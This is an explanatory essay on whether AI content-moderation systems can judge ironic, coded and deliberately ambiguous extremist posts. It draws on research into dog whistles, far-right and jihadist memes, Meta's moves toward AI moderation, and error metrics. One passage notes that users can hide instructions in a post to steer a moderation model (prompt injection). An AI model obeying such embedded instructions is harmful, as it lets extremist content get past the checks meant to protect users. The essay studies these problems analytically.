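# Can AI moderation systems reliably judge ironic and ambiguous extremist content?

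## What the systems are asked to judge, and what reliable means

Content moderation means deciding which posts on an online platform break its rules, and AI systems now do a large share of it. Some posts are hard to judge because the same words carry two meanings. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn et al., 2023) gives the example "we need to end the cosmopolitan experiment". Many readers take "cosmopolitan" to mean worldly and read the sentence as a complaint about globalisation or well-travelled elites, but a smaller audience takes it to mean Jewish and reads the sentence as an attack on Jews. Researchers call an expression a dog whistle when it has an ordinary meaning for most people and a second, often hateful, meaning for insiders.

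How to read the sentence depends heavily on who wrote it. If a member of an antisemitic group posts it for followers who know the code, it is hostile, though the author can still deny that. If a satirist gives the line to a pompous character to mock that group, the joke still relies on readers catching the coded meaning, but the group is now the target. A reporter who quotes the line in an article about antisemitic slogans isn't asserting it. Someone who has never heard of the code could write it and mean only that globalisation has gone badly.

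Mendelsohn and colleagues explain the double reading through persona, the identity a speaker signals along with the message. Insiders pick up both and so arrive at the coded meaning, while outsiders pick up only the message and take it literally. This gives the speaker plausible deniability, because they can fall back on the harmless reading when challenged. Most of the 340 expressions in the researchers' glossary have harmless literal meanings, which may well be more common than the coded ones. "Bankers" has served as antisemitic code, but people who write it are usually talking about bankers, so a list of forbidden words would handle such terms badly.

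Extremist content means posts that promote, praise or recruit for movements that advocate violence against a group or its exclusion, though the exact definition varies between platforms and laws. Extremists often write in jokes and codes, partly so that they can deny what they meant, and platforms increasingly use AI to separate their posts from everyone else's. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reported that AI did about half of the content review at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in June 2026, and that the company expected the share to grow by the end of the year.

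### Meaning, intention and rule

A platform that gives the "cosmopolitan" post to an AI system could be asking what the post means, what its author intended, or whether it breaks a written rule. Formally, moderation is only about the rule, but it is often impossible to tell whether a post breaks the rule without also deciding what it means or what its author intended.

Under its *Hateful Conduct* policy, for instance, Meta removes calls to exclude or segregate people because of characteristics such as religion or ethnicity. The policy covers attacks on people, not on concepts or institutions, so whether the post breaks it depends on what "cosmopolitan" means. Read literally, a "cosmopolitan experiment" is a concept, and the post is allowed. But Meta also treats some words as proxies for a protected group, depending on "local nuance". If "cosmopolitan" is one of those words in this post, the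 post looks like a call to exclude Jews.

Meta's exceptions depend on the author's intention. People may repeat hateful speech to condemn it or report on it, and satire is allowed if the author is mocking or criticising the offending element. But Meta adds that "where intention is unclear, we may remove content." A moderator applying that clause only has to judge whether the author made their intention clear, not what it was. That is easier, but it means authors risk having ambiguous posts removed, and satirists can't easily make their intention clear because explaining a joke largely spoils it.

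*Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025), a decision by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, covered three Instagram posts. Two contained the Odal rune, an old letter that the Nazis appropriated. In one, the rune appeared with a "Defend Europe" T-shirt showing an assault rifle and a necklace combining an iron cross with a swastika. Meta removed that post, and the Board agreed. In the other, which stayed up, an artist had drawn the rune around a sword, added a quotation from the writer Ernst Jünger and offered prints for sale. The Board thought that a single additional sign, such as the sword, was not enough to justify removal, but that the combination of signs in the "Defend Europe" post was.

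The remaining post showed a woman with the words "Slavic Army" and a Kolovrat, a swastika-like symbol that neo-Nazis and some neo-pagans use. Meta removed it as a reference to white nationalism. A majority of the Board also supported removal, but because they thought the post glorified white nationalism. A minority thought it broke no rule, since Slavic pride also has cultural and historical meanings. They disagreed despite having the same post, the same policy, plenty of time and expert advice. Under that policy, Meta also removes "unclear humor" about the organisations and ideologies it bans, and again defaults to removal when intent is ambiguous.

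A precisely worded rule may lose its precision when an AI system applies it. In *Bending the Rules*, Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) use a distinction from legal theory between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because whoever enforces it must judge what is unreasonable. The researchers argue that Facebook's written hate speech policy moved towards rules over the years, while enforcement by language models (AI systems that read and write text) works more like a standard. If they are right, users can study the published rule and still not know how the system will treat a borderline joke.

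### From upload to appeal

Platforms differ in the details, but a post tends to meet the same steps in roughly the same order.

The first step is matching, in which the system compares a new post with material that moderators have already judged. If the two are identical or nearly so, it repeats the earlier decision or, as TSPA's *Common Automation Models* notes, sends the post to a person for confirmation. The digital-rights group EFF traces automated moderation back through keyword lists and "hash-matching", which compares digital fingerprints of files and has long been used against terrorist material and child abuse images. Matching works well on a meme that thousands of people repost, but if the earlier decision was wrong, the system repeats the mistake on the copies. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) describes a case in which a human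 reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to Meta's bank of banned images, and the system then removed copies across the platform. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case.

Small edits also cause errors. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a false health headline, a screenshot of it with a menu bar at the top, and a near-identical picture in which two changed words make the headline true. A person sees at once that the screenshot makes the same claim and the edited version doesn't, but software that compares pictures can easily get both wrong. It could likewise mistake a satirist's two-word edit of an extremist meme for the original.

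A post that matches nothing goes to a classifier, a model that sorts posts into categories. Engineers train it on examples that people have already labeled, and it returns a score. *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025) reports that platforms have used such models since around 2016. Google's Perspective API, which Mendelsohn and colleagues tested, gives a text a score between 0 and 1 for attributes such as toxicity. The toxicity score estimates the probability that a reader would find the text toxic, not the probability that it breaks a given platform's rules. These probabilities differ greatly for a dog whistle, because most readers are outsiders and find nothing wrong.

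The newer step is a language model that receives the rules together with the post. *Policy-as-prompt* is the usual name for this, and *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) sets out its attraction: a platform can change its policy by editing the text it gives the model, with no retraining. The platform can supply the policy alone, or add examples of posts that do and don't break it. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) puts the task formally. Join an instruction $I$, a policy $P$ and the content $C$ into one input $q$; the model then estimates

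$$P_\theta(y=1 \mid q), \qquad q = (I, P, C),$$

where $y=1$ means that the post violates the policy and $\theta$ stands for the model's learned parameters. The sample input in that work also includes the account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts. For the "cosmopolitan" sentence those extras could decide everything, since they may be the only evidence of whether the author is a satirist or a member of the group.

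Some platforms' systems have missed that kind of evidence. The Oversight Board describes a Polish post with a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag and a caption about curtains that hang themselves. In their biography, the user admitted to being transphobic. Meta's automated systems missed these clues, and the Board overturned Meta's original decision to leave the post up. Participants in the discussion behind the Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* said that AI tools generally do fairly well when the text or image itself is enough to judge by, as with nudity, and far less well when the answer depends on something outside it.

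Judging memes requires a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The prompt in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tells a model to act as an expert moderator. It then provides the community guidelines for deciding whether a post needs moderation, a labelling policy for choosing the category, and the post's text and images.

Language models have not fully replaced classifiers. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents a model that takes a policy and a post and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. However, OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, and that the new model can be slow and expensive to run. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes a system for a video platform in which a cheaper model discards whatever looks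 low-risk and passes only the suspicious remainder to a large one. This is a sensible way to reduce the expense, but a coded post that looks innocent to the cheaper model never reaches the large one, which might have interpreted it correctly.

The threshold is the score above which the platform acts on a post. At Meta, one model makes the prediction and a separate system decides whether to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to human reviewers (referral). The company chooses the threshold and can change it overnight. At the start of the Israel–Gaza war in 2023, Meta temporarily lowered its thresholds for content from the region. According to the Oversight Board, this caught more violating posts but also removed a great deal of material that broke no rule. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a division of labour in which human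 experts handle the hard cases, including those with ambiguous intent, and the model supplies them with reasons.

The last stage is the appeal. In February 2024 alone, Meta received more than seven million appeals against removals under its hate speech rules. Eight in ten people who appealed used a new option to add context, and one in three of those chose "it was a joke". Some were no doubt telling the truth. An appeal doesn't guarantee human review. In a case about footage of a strike at al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza, the Oversight Board found that automated systems had both removed the post and rejected the appeal.

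### How researchers count the errors

Take 100 posts, of which 20 break the rules, and a system that flags 24.

| | Breaks the rules | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the post | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| System leaves the post up | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The 8 permitted posts that the system flagged are false positives, and the 4 violating posts that it left up are false negatives. Too many false positives on a platform is called over-enforcement, and too many false negatives is called under-enforcement.

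In an example with 100 posts, 20 break the rules, and the system flags 24, including 16 of those 20. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules, here 16 of 24, or 67%. Recall is the share of violating posts that the system catches, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of permitted posts that it wrongly flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. A third of the flagged posts are permitted, even though recall is fairly high and the false positive rate fairly low. On a real platform, violating posts are much rarer than one in five, which makes precision worse. Accuracy, the share of all posts classified correctly, is 88%, but it is a poor guide because a system that flagged nothing would score 80%.

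F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \approx 0.73.$$

The F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. It does not count the 72 posts that the system correctly left alone, and it weights precision and recall equally, even if a platform considers a wrong removal more or less harmful than a missed threat. OpenAI reports F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3% for the larger version of its policy-reading model on two general moderation test sets.

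All of these figures depend on one threshold. A lower threshold might catch 18 of the 20 violating posts but wrongly flag 18 permitted ones, raising recall to 90% and reducing precision to 50%. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds, though someone must still choose one to use the system. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen violating post scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The 20 violating and 80 permitted posts make 1,600 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.9 would mean that the violating post scores higher in 1,440 of them.

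The meaning of a percentage depends on what it is a percentage of. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda content that Facebook removed, AI had flagged 99% before any human saw it, a figure that EFF quotes in its history. This is a share of the posts Facebook removed, so it excludes coded posts that nobody noticed and measures neither precision nor recall. The table has a different weakness, because it assumes that somebody knows which 20 posts break the rules.

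### Three senses of "reliable"

In one sense, a system is reliable if it gives the same answer each time it sees the same post, even when the rule is worded differently. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that putting the rules in a prompt is not, on its own, stable enough to deliver what its supporters expect, partly because users can hide instructions in a post to steer the model (prompt injection). Consistency matters because people can't follow rules that change from one post to the next. But a system can be consistent and still make mistakes, as a filter would if it permitted every post containing the word "cosmopolitan", including those that use it as an antisemitic code word.

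People may also call a system reliable if it agrees with competent human readers. Meta reports in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it compares a new system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the system only if it consistently does better than current methods. Choosing which humans to use as the standard is difficult. Meta's *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025) describes two posts that used monkey emojis to refer to Black people. Meta left both up after a first review but decided after a second that they broke its rules, so a system that agreed with the first review would have been wrong by the standard of the second.

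A system is reliable in use if it makes few enough errors, of a tolerable kind, on the posts people actually write. No measurement can settle how many errors are acceptable. A false positive rate of 1% may be excellent in a laboratory, but on a platform with hundreds of millions of new posts a day it means millions of wrong decisions. Results for one kind of content also don't carry over to another. Meta says its newer systems better understand code words, emoji meanings and niche subcultures, and it reports that they caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The other gains it lists are in scams and impersonation, and it gives no figure for hateful or extremist posts, let alone ironic ones.

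A system can pass on one of these senses and fail on another, so the later sections test all three.

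## How extremists use irony and deliberate ambiguity

Many posts are ambiguous by accident, because people write quickly, leave out context that their friends already have, or make jokes that only work out loud. But ambiguity can also help the writer, and extremists have more reason than most to use it. Deliberately ambiguous posts are harder to judge than careless ones because their writers have usually left out whatever would make the meaning clear.

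### Why people choose to be unclear

The idea of strategic ambiguity comes from research on ordinary organisations. In 1984 the communication researcher Eisenberg objected to the standard advice that people at work should always be as clear as possible. He argued that people have several goals, which often conflict, so a vague message can work better than a clear one. It can unite people who disagree ("unified diversity"), make change easier, and help those with privileged positions to keep them. If a company promises to "put quality first", the engineers and the sales staff can each assume that management agrees with them, and management can change its plans later without breaking the promise.

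Extremist movements also have to hold together people who disagree. Some supporters may want less immigration and others a race war, and a slogan that both groups can repeat keeps them both in the movement. The comparison is limited because Eisenberg was writing about workplaces, where speaking clearly rarely gets anyone banned or prosecuted. People who face those penalties also need a way to deny what they meant, and philosophers of language have studied how these denials work.

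Speakers can most easily deny a second meaning when most listeners never notice it. In *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, Saul (2018) calls a dog whistle overt when its intended audience consciously decodes it. In his 2003 State of the Union speech, George W. Bush spoke of a "wonder-working power" in the goodness of the American people. Most listeners heard a stock political phrase, but fundamentalist Christians use those words for the power of Christ. They could hear a religious message, or just notice that Bush talked the way they did.

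A covert dog whistle influences people who don't notice it. Saul's main example is an advertisement from George H. W. Bush's 1988 presidential campaign about Willie Horton, a convict who raped a woman and stabbed a man while on temporary release from prison. The ad never mentioned race, but it showed a photograph of Horton, who was Black. Saul reviews research by the political scientist Tali Mendelberg, who found that the ad made racially resentful voters more likely to favour Bush, but didn't make voters more resentful. The effect weakened once the politician Jesse Jackson publicly called the ad racist. Moderators can't learn a covert dog whistle from a community that uses it, as they can with an overt code, because even the people it influences are unaware of it.

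Speakers can also escape blame when everybody has understood them. Camp's *Just saying, just kidding* starts with Henry II, who reputedly asked in 1170 whether no one would rid him of a meddlesome priest. His knights killed Thomas Becket, the Archbishop of Canterbury, and Henry denied having wanted that. In Camp's analysis, the speaker says something harmless to convey something risky. When challenged about the risky message, they reply that they were just saying the harmless one. If they phrased it as a joke, they can also claim that they were just kidding about what they said.

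Camp doesn't think these defences always succeed, because speakers remain accountable if every reasonable interpretation of their words commits them to the risky message. The test is how a reasonable speaker would expect a reasonable listener to take the words in context, whatever the actual speaker later claims to have meant. This test should suit platforms, which can't check speakers' intentions, although they would still need to know the context. Camp also notes that some speakers aren't entirely sure whether they were joking, in which case there is no intention for a moderator to discover.

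### One post and its audiences

For *Only Playing*, N'Guessan (2024) spent 12 months observing a far-right community that formed around a German YouTuber. Members called migrants "Goldstücke" (roughly, treasures) and "Raketenwissenschaftler" (rocket scientists). They took these compliments from people who argue that Germany needs skilled immigrants, and used them with contempt. A hypothetical post of this kind might show people queuing outside an asylum office, with the caption "More rocket scientists".

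The caption is a compliment if read literally, but other members know the term, so they understand the contempt and learn that the author is one of them. N'Guessan thinks signaling membership matters at least as much as hiding the message, because people come to feel part of the group by using its language correctly, even if nobody has formally admitted them.

Someone outside the group may see that the caption is sarcastic without knowing where the phrase comes from. They can find it funny without agreeing to anything, and perhaps look at the account's other posts. Many of the members N'Guessan interviewed started as "lurkers", who watched livestreams and looked at memes but didn't take part. Later they joined chat groups, and some organised "raids", in which users flood an opponent's stream with comments.

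If someone objects, the author can say that the joke was about politicians who oversold immigration, and that everyone is allowed to criticise politicians. The person objecting also risks looking like someone who can't take a joke. Camp describes an exchange from 1973 in which President Nixon teased the reporter Helen Thomas about wearing trousers and then told her to change, to roaring laughter. If she had challenged him, she would have looked humourless. A person who complains about the "rocket scientists" caption runs the same risk, and may become the subject of the next meme.

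Unfortunately for moderators, the author's defence could be true. As with the "cosmopolitan" sentence, someone with no far-right connections could write the same post, perhaps to mock a government forecast about skilled workers.

The look of a meme can also support the "just joking" defence. Far-right memes often have clashing fonts, crude cropping and spelling mistakes, and Bricker (2025), in *The degenerative aesthetics of the dankest meme lords*, argues that much of this is deliberate. A shoddy picture looks too silly to be a political statement, which makes the defence easier to believe. Bricker's reading is plausible, but many harmless memes are just as ugly, so shoddiness is not evidence of extremism.

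Extremists also use irony as a defence offline. In November 2016, the American white supremacist Richard Spencer ended a conference with the words "heil Trump, heil our people", and audience members gave Nazi salutes. Spencer later said they did so "in a spirit of irony and exuberance". *Schrödinger's Joke* (Stoner, 2023) compares such statements to Schrödinger's cat, which is both alive and dead until somebody looks in the box. Supporters can take the salute seriously, and extremists can call it a joke if a critic complains.

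### The Daily Stormer's instructions to its writers

People who use irony this way rarely explain it in writing. An exception is a 17-page style guide for the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi website run by Andrew Anglin. A journalist obtained the guide for HuffPost's 2017 article *This Is The Daily Stormer's Playbook*. The site's system administrator, Andrew Auernheimer, had shared it in a chat channel while recruiting writers. He offered them $14.88 an article, a coded figure in which 14 stands for a fourteen-word white supremacist slogan and 88 for "Heil Hitler", since H is the eighth letter of the alphabet.

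Much of the guide covers grammar and formatting, and the rest covers how to win over readers who aren't yet neo-Nazis. Anglin tells writers to use plenty of memes and to quote mainstream news articles at length, because this lends the site some of their credibility. He expects curiosity and "naughty humor" to bring people in. Racial slurs should sound half-joking, and readers who are new to the ideology "should not be able to tell if we are joking or not", according to the extracts in The Forward's *Leaked Playbook Shows How The Daily Stormer Makes Anti-Semitism Cool*. Anglin then adds that the irony is a ploy and that he does want to murder Jews. Elsewhere he asks writers to dehumanise their enemies until people are "ready to laugh at their deaths".

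Anglin has said similar things in public. In a 2018 podcast interview, he described his site as "mainly designed to target children" and said that young readers were passing its memes to their friends. The interview is quoted in *Andrew Anglin*, a profile by the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), which tracks American hate groups.

Anglin's writers use slurs openly and leave readers unsure whether they mean them, so the guide isn't really about coded language such as dog whistles, which hide hostility from outsiders. The two present moderators with different problems. To catch a dog whistle, a system has to know what the words mean. A half-joking slur has an obvious meaning, but the moderator has to decide whether the joke excuses it. A platform can avoid that decision by banning the slur whatever the author's tone, although it then also removes posts by people who quote the slur to condemn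 it.

The guide is very direct evidence of intent, but only for one website in one period. It doesn't show how many other groups gave similar instructions, or whether the people who share the resulting memes know about the plan. HuffPost's article concludes that people who joke in this way "always, always" mean it. A single guide can't prove that, and N'Guessan's fieldwork gives some reason to doubt it.

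### What far-right channels post

Researchers can show how common the practice is by recording the features of a large number of posts, a method called content analysis. Schmid, Schulze and Drexel (2025), in *Memes, humor, and the far right’s strategic mainstreaming*, examined 1,200 memes posted in 2020 and 2021 in German-language far-right channels on the messaging app Telegram. They coded each meme by hand for type of humour and content. The content categories ranged from hate speech and explicit far-right narratives, such as xenophobia, to milder material, such as hostility to elites and praise of the in-group. They then compared these features with the number of views.

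Humour and the milder kinds of content were more common than explicit far-right narratives. In *Unmasking the Dark Side of Humour*, a summary of the study, the researchers report that aggressive humour and parody or satire were the most frequent types. The results on views are more surprising:

| | Association with views |
|---|---|
| Humour alone | Fewer |
| Extreme far-right narrative alone | Fewer |
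| Both together | Significantly more |

Humour was associated with a larger audience only when the meme also carried an extreme message. Schmid and colleagues read this as a sign that jokes make such messages acceptable to people who would otherwise avoid them.

That may be right, but view counts can't establish it. Nobody assigned the jokes at random, so the combined memes may also have differed from the others in ways such as being better made. Most viewers had presumably sought out a far-right Telegram channel, so they weren't a cross-section of the public. They may simply enjoy an extreme joke more than an extreme slogan or a mild joke.

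Telegram did little moderation, so users there had little reason to evade it, yet they still preferred humour and milder content. Evading moderators therefore can't be the only purpose of the jokes, unless many of the memes came from stricter platforms or were meant for them. Moderation does seem to matter on those platforms. N'Guessan reports that open references to Nazism have largely disappeared there, partly because moderators spot them easily and ban the accounts.

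Rees (2025) studied more openly extreme material in *Lessons for Extremist Content Moderation*, a doctoral thesis at Swansea University. The thesis examines over 25,000 images that officially designated extreme-right groups posted on Telegram. Islamic State's graphic propaganda has a distinctive look that platforms can recognise, and Rees asked whether extreme-right propaganda does too, and whether it differs between groups. He developed a framework for recording each image's narrative, format, shock value and symbols. He recommends, among other things, that platforms use extreme-right symbols when moderating content.

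Symbols are easier to detect than irony, but images from known extremist groups can only show which symbols those groups use. A platform also needs to know how often other people use the same symbols, and they use some of them quite often. For example, the Odal rune in the artist's drawing that the Oversight Board left up would count as a match.

The apparent target of a joke can also be misleading. For *Strong men create good memes*, Smirnova and Makhortykh (2026) collected 404,013 images from 31 pro-Kremlin far-right Telegram channels and analysed the memes that showed leading politicians. Many mocked former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev as a drunk with no real power. The researchers don't take this as opposition to the government, because blaming subordinates is an old way of protecting the ruler and the same channels presented Vladimir Putin as a strong leader.

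### Jihadist jokes and violence without an ideology

Extremists outside the far right use these tactics too. According to the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2024), a research network, Islamic State sympathisers use memes because humour attracts young people who wouldn't sit through a lecture on doctrine and makes the propaganda harder for platforms and police to recognise. These are much the same reasons that Anglin gave his writers and that N'Guessan found behind coded far-right language.

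In Indonesia, however, many people who post jihadist jokes seem not to be jihadists. For GNET's *Meme-To-Radicalisation Pipeline* (2026), Jonathan Suseno Sarwono collected TikTok and Instagram posts between March and August 2026. He searched for jihadist songs (nasheeds) and phrases that mix Indonesian slang with extremist terms, then followed the platforms' recommendations to similar accounts. He found many accounts that put Islamic State footage or nasheeds into satirical memes about everyday economic complaints. Most of the creators had no real ideological ties to the group. He had to read the comments to distinguish people who enjoyed dark humour from people who supported the propaganda.

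Sarwono still considers the trend a serious threat, because it makes extremist symbols familiar and gives real sympathisers a place to find recruits. The first claim is easy to believe, but the second is a warning about what could happen, because his method can't show whether anyone who laughed at the memes later joined a network. VOX-Pol's *Jihadi Nasheed on Indonesian TikTok*, published in April 2026 by another research network on online extremism, reached a more cautious conclusion about similar material. Some users had paired one militant nasheed with jokes and gaming clips, while another nasheed accompanied solemn videos that invited reverence. The analysis found no "neat radicalisation pipeline", but suggested that repeated exposure makes militant songs feel ordinary.

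The material is also becoming easier to make. In September 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London-based research organisation, reported in *Generation 'Slop Jihad'* that younger jihadist supporters had started using AI-generated content, and that this was changing the look of jihadist propaganda.

Sometimes even an attack doesn't reveal what the attacker believed. On 7 November 2025 a bombing at a Jakarta high school injured 96 people. The suspect, a student, had a toy rifle inscribed with "welcome to hell" and the names of white supremacist killers, according to Malay Mail's *‘Welcome to hell’* (2026), which treated the case as an example of white supremacist content radicalising teenagers. But Jamestown Foundation's *SMAN 72 School Bombing in Indonesia* reports that the suspect's notebook contained no far-right ideology. It listed things he hated, including women and a racial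 slur but also bullies, loud people and "mankind", and his main complaint was that he had no close relationships. The analysis links him chiefly to the True Crime Community, an online subculture of people fascinated by mass killers. Atha's *The Jakarta Bombing* (2026) also emphasises the memes and visual symbols he had picked up from decentralised online communities around the world.

A photo of that rifle would break most platforms' rules whatever its owner believed, because it celebrates murderers. But a system that has to name the ideology behind it could easily get it wrong, and even people who had seen the notebook disagreed about it. The problem may be growing. ISD's *TikTok and the mainstreaming of the True Crime Community* (2026) reports that the community's violent content has reached wider audiences since users moved from Tumblr to TikTok, while linked attacks have risen sharply.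 The timing alone doesn't show that the wider audience caused the attacks.

None of these studies covers left-wing extremists. There is no obvious reason irony should be less useful to them, and Bricker argues that satire has no fixed political direction, but an argument about satire can't show how commonly left-wing extremists use irony.

### The people who say they are only playing

In May 2024 a video went viral of young Germans at a party singing "foreigners out, Germany for Germans" to the tune of the dance hit "L'amour toujours". One of the women in it later said she had "merely participated in a meme". N'Guessan had heard similar excuses throughout her fieldwork. Some members told her they were "larping" fascism, a term from live-action role-playing, or that they posted racist material only because it caused the most outrage. Others said the memes were fun and useful but had a deadly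 serious purpose, because they believed in a plot to replace white people through immigration.

N'Guessan takes the first group's claim seriously but does not accept that it makes the posts harmless. Joking was important in the community, and members who got the tone wrong came under suspicion. When one user posted a meme that joked about gassing Jews, another suggested that the author must be a trainee from Germany's domestic intelligence agency, reasoning that only an undercover agent would be so crude. A moderator of the group's chat server called for journalists to be killed and insisted that no peaceful solution was left. The YouTuber accused him of "pretty unironically playing the Tarrant game", a reference to the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, and the moderator lost his position.

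There is little reason to read that as a principled stand against violence, since the YouTuber also complained that such memes gave the media what they wanted and told members they could go on using racist slurs. Another member worried about the group's "image and optics" when users put Nazi symbols in their profiles. A user who had done so replied that he was parodying a gaming ideology and that anyone who took him seriously had a problem. Neither N'Guessan nor the other members could check whether it was a parody.

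N'Guessan borrows the performance theorist Richard Schechner's term "dark play" for games in which the players aren't sure whether they are playing. This is close to Camp's point about speakers who don't know whether they meant what they said. It also explains why N'Guessan rejects the choice between fun and politics. After the party video, some users replaced the racist words with a nonsense rhyme about smoke detectors that has the same vowels, or just imitated the tune ("döp, dö dö döp"). She reports that the people who celebrated these versions knew the original words and that most of them agreed with the message, so they meant it even while they were playing.

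The fieldwork followed one small German community, so we can't use it to estimate what proportion of people who post extremist jokes are mostly playing. But together with the Indonesian study, it suggests that not all of them are committed propagandists. A platform might still reasonably remove the posts, because viewers see the same meme whether or not the author was serious. It would have less reason to treat every author as an extremist, for example by reporting them to the police.

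### What the jokes do to their audience

Researchers worry that extremist humour makes hateful ideas seem normal, strengthens the group and draws in recruits. The evidence on group bonding is mostly observational but fairly direct. When an anti-racist foundation described the YouTuber N'Guessan studied as the leader of a far-right troll community, his followers spent weeks joking proudly about their "troll army", and one asked for a pay rise to cover the gas bill. N'Guessan admits that after long hours in the livestreams she sometimes laughed along, which made her deeply uncomfortable.

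On normalisation, Schmid and colleagues cite earlier findings that even people with no connection to a dispute judge hateful content less negatively when it comes with humour. The effect measured was an immediate reaction, which doesn't establish whether people who react mildly to a single meme would come to accept its message after months of exposure. Schmid and colleagues' own data on views don't settle that question.

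The best-controlled evidence concerns mainstream politics. Saul describes an experiment in which psychologists asked people about spending on prisons and varied whether the question contained the phrase "inner city", which many Americans associate with Black people. The phrase seemed to work much like the Horton ad, by making people's existing racial attitudes influence their answers. Because the psychologists assigned the wording at random, they could attribute the difference in answers to the phrase. But they measured answers to only one survey question, and the experiment doesn't show that coded language can turn anyone into an extremist.

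Claims about recruitment and violence rest on weaker evidence. Schmid (2023), in *Humorous hate speech on social media*, notes that the gunman in the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting published the contents of his server on the chat platform Discord shortly before the attack. The server was full of racist, misogynistic and homophobic memes, which Schmid says inspired the attack. The memes may well have contributed, but people with violent views also collect violent memes, and one man's collection can't show which came first. Stoner makes a similar argument about desensitisation, citing a version of the Christchurch attack that users built in the game Roblox and an edit of the killer's livestream with a "kill count" added. These show how some people treated the murders afterwards, but Stoner doesn't measure whether seeing them changed anyone.

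Humour can also have effects its author didn't intend. In 2009, LaMarre, Landreville and Beam studied reactions to *The Colbert Report*, an American television programme in which the comedian Stephen Colbert parodied a conservative commentator. Their 332 participants found him about equally funny whatever their politics, but conservatives were more likely to think he was only pretending to joke and meant what he said, while liberals were more likely to see satire. Colbert's character was far milder than a neo-Nazi, but his viewers had a whole show to judge him by, which is more context than a meme usually provides. If people misread him anyway, some neo-Nazis will probably enjoy a meme that parodies neo-Nazism and share it as praise, so the platform will have the same image posted with opposite meanings.

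## Three answers to the question

People who disagree about whether AI can judge a neo-Nazi joke often disagree first about why it is hard to judge. Meta and OpenAI think the main difficulty is understanding the post, and that newer models understand posts well enough to judge them at least as well as human reviewers. The Oversight Board and EFF think a post often lacks the information needed to settle its meaning, so even a perfect reader could misjudge it. Some researchers who study how people label text argue that certain posts have no single correct label.

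Hardly anyone holds any of these positions without qualification. Meta still reserves some decisions for people, and the Oversight Board expects benefits from the new models.

### Models can do at least as well as the reviewers they replace

The case for AI models starts with the error rate of earlier moderation. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that in December 2024 the company removed millions of pieces of content every day, and that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. Human reviewers and older software made those removals. A new system can therefore misread many jokes and still be an improvement, so a critic has to show that the earlier system would have read them correctly.

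In March 2026 Meta announced that it would move to more advanced AI systems over the next few years, wherever they consistently outperformed its current methods. Meta (2026) says the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. The company also claims that they adapt to niche subcultures, emoji meanings and changing code words. If so, they could recognise the German "rocket scientists" joke, which a reviewer from outside the community could easily mistake for a compliment.

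Hutchinson reported in June that Meta wanted AI to do 90% of content review by the end of 2026, though The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* limits that target to some types of content. Both drew on reporting by the Financial Times. According to The Decoder, Meta argues that traditional classifiers struggle with satire and changing language, and it expects language models to handle nuance better.

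This expectation is reasonable because a language model has already learned from a wide range of text, including jokes and slang. When extremists adopt a new code, the platform can explain it in the prompt instead of collecting new examples for a classifier.

One of Meta's examples shows how wide reading might help with coded posts. Someone logged in to an account from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. A human reviewer might have found each change harmless, but the AI identified the combination as a takeover. A hostile meme can work similarly, by combining an ordinary picture with an ordinary phrase that means something else to insiders. But a meme's meaning is harder to confirm than a takeover, which the account's owner can verify.

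Like the gains on sexual solicitation, the other detailed results from March concern things that people can check rather than ironic extremism. The systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught and cut user reports of the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%.

Meta gave broader figures in November 2026, after employees told the Guardian that its systems often missed nuance. It replied that, on average, the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more actual violations (Dupré, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, 2026). Meta attributed these figures to its "latest tests", but it had already given the Financial Times the same percentages in June (heise online, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, 2026), so the November statement is not evidence of progress since then.

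An AI system can also make fewer mistakes than reviewers overall but more on ironic posts. Suppose reviewers make 1,000 mistakes on a set of posts, 900 on ordinary posts and 100 on ironic ones. A system that makes 750 mistakes on the ordinary posts and 120 on the ironic ones makes 870 altogether, which is 13% fewer overall but 20% more on irony. Meta's statement has no breakdown by type of post, so it is just as possible that the systems are especially good at irony.

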